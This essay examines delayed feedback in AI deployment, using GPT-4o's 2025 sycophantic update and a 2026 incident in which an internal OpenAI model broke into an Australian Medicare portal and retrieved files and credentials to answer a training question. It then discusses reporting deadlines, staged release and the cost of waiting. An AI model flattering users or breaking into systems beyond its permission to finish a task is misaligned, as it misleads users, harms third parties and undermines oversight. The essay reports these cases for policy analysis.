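In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

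OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer, more cautious account published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. It believed these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

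The episode is therefore only moderate evidence about the timing of feedback. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update trained on later ratings. Some users might still have liked the flattery a month later, so waiting might not have solved the problem. RLHS gives better evidence because the only thing it changed was when people rated the advice.

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. Those users seemed to like it, and most formal tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user results. The company now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

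The mistake was quick to fix because users could see the flattery in the answers. If the new model had instead given slightly worse advice about savings, users would have had little reason to complain that weekend, and the update might have stayed in use for years. Even in this case, restoring the old model could not undo decisions people had made with the new one's encouragement.

### From breach to notice

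OpenAI took much longer to report a breach of an Australian government website in 2026. An internal model was working on a training question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it couldn't find the figures, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands and retrieved internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

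In November 2026 the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct most of this timeline, in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
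| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister's announcement becomes public in Australia | 97 |

Only two of the four parts of a delay, noticing and reporting, contributed here, because the outcome occurred at once and a single case was enough. OpenAI could have noticed sooner, because its logs already contained the evidence. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of earlier runs, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Services Australia could have noticed too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating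 why its own systems missed the breach.

OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days before emailing an address meant for tips from the public, and its report was still inaccurate. The email said there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But the company's later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)).

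### Reporting deadlines

Some laws now limit how long an AI company can wait before reporting serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for doing so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its own deadlines.

| | Incident | Time allowed after discovery |
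|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |

Neither set of deadlines clearly covers the Medicare breach. The model was internal, the website was in Australia, and California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a link to catastrophic risk. Assuming OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a similar rule with a five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, saving 24 of the 83 days, and one with a 15-day limit would have required it by 27 August, saving 14.

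Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, because both deadlines start at discovery. This could give a company a reason not to search its logs, so a reporting deadline works best together with a duty to monitor.

Australia has not yet set a deadline for AI safety reporting. A government review recommended that the country "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted this and 17 other recommendations in November, and Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that it will create a safety regulator. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations themselves create no duty to report and set no start date.

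OpenAI has become faster at reporting hacks, though it has no legal deadline. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, shortly before the October hearing. The company was under intense public scrutiny at the time, so this doesn't show how quickly it would report a hack without that scrutiny.

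### Limiting harm during the wait

Developers can reduce the harm from late feedback in several ways, but most of them leave the wait for the outcome unchanged:

| Measure | What it reduces | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The number of people affected before results arrive | The time until the first result |
| Reversible decisions | The harm that remains after someone finds a mistake | The time needed to find it |
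| Logged predictions | The effort of checking, and arguments about what the system advised | The wait for the outcome |
| Scheduled follow-up | The time until someone notices and reports the outcome | The wait for the outcome |

Staged release works only if the stages are long enough. Suppose the system from the earlier example advises 1,000 people on its first day, then stops for 180 days until all their results are in. If the advice went wrong for 4% of them instead of the expected 2%, there would be about 40 bad results instead of 20, enough to reveal the problem. Only 1,000 people would have faced the risk, compared with 180,000 under a full release.

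If the developers instead start with ten recommendations a day and double the number every week until they reach 1,000, they get there after seven weeks. By the time the first result arrives, about 140,000 recommendations have no result yet. A gradual rollout like this can catch crashes and offensive answers, but it is almost useless for detecting harm that takes six months to appear.

A small first stage can also miss rare harm. If one recommendation in 10,000 causes a death, there is a 90% chance that it will kill none of the first 1,000 people. Choosing the first users at random makes everyone else a comparison group, which doctors lacked for the heart drugs before CAST.

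There is little evidence on how much harm the staged release of AI models has prevented. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and reported before the last release that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nobody can tell from this whether staging prevented misuse or the model was harmless anyway.

Reversible decisions are useful even when the outcome takes years. Suppose an AI adviser recommends that someone sell her house and move abroad. She could rent the house out for a year first. If a mistaken sale would cost her $50,000, a mistaken year abroad $10,000 and keeping the option open $1,000, then renting it out first is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2.5%. The advantage is much smaller if a year isn't long enough to find out whether she likes living there. Some decisions, such as having an operation, can't be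 made reversible.

A system can log a prediction with each recommendation, for example that a new diet will lower a patient's blood pressure by ten points within three months. Someone can then compare the prediction with the measurement without having to infer what the advice was supposed to achieve. The record should also include the model version, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time the result arrives, and a customer seeking compensation will need to show which system gave the advice.

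The Australian case shows that logs can help find past mistakes. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in records of old runs. Anthropic, another AI company, told the October hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. But logs reveal mistakes only after somebody reads them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare breach and alerted staff for urgent review, but the only public evidence for this is the company's own statement.

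Scheduled follow-up sets a date for someone to check the results. The average delay in finding a visible problem is half the time between checks, so staff who review a system's records every 30 days find it after about 15 days, and weekly reviews cut this to three and a half. For advice to individuals, the developer could ask each person after six months what happened. People who reply may differ from those who don't, so the developer should make an extra effort to reach some of the people who didn't reply. Follow-up is also useful for advice whose results take decades, because it can at least find the failures that appear early.

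### The cost of waiting

Holding back an AI adviser also harms people if its advice is better than what they would otherwise get. Someone who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer may have no adviser at all during the trial. Accelerated drug approval exists because waiting for treatment can similarly harm patients with serious illnesses.

Suppose the developers think there is a 90% chance that their system helps, on balance, four people in every 100. They think there is a 10% chance that it harms, on balance, ten in every 100. The expected effect of using it is

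0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 people helped per 100

In the example above, a trial with 1,000 people withholds advice from 179,000 others for six months. On these figures, about 4,700 fewer people benefit, so the developers should release the system to everyone and monitor the results. If the bad case would instead harm 50 people in every 100, the expected effect is 1.4 people harmed per 100, so the small trial is better.

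This calculation counts every benefit and harm equally. If the benefit is a slightly better phone contract and the harm is a lost home, caution makes sense at a much lower chance of harm. It also makes sense when the system replaces good human advice instead of advising people who had none.

When results take five years to appear, a full-length trial is rarely practical because developers will have replaced the system several times before the trial ends. They could release the system sooner for uses where people can undo a mistake, and restrict it for longer where they can't. For example, a budgeting assistant could suggest monthly savings plans from the start but leave the decision to cash in a pension to a human adviser who will still be answerable when the client retires.
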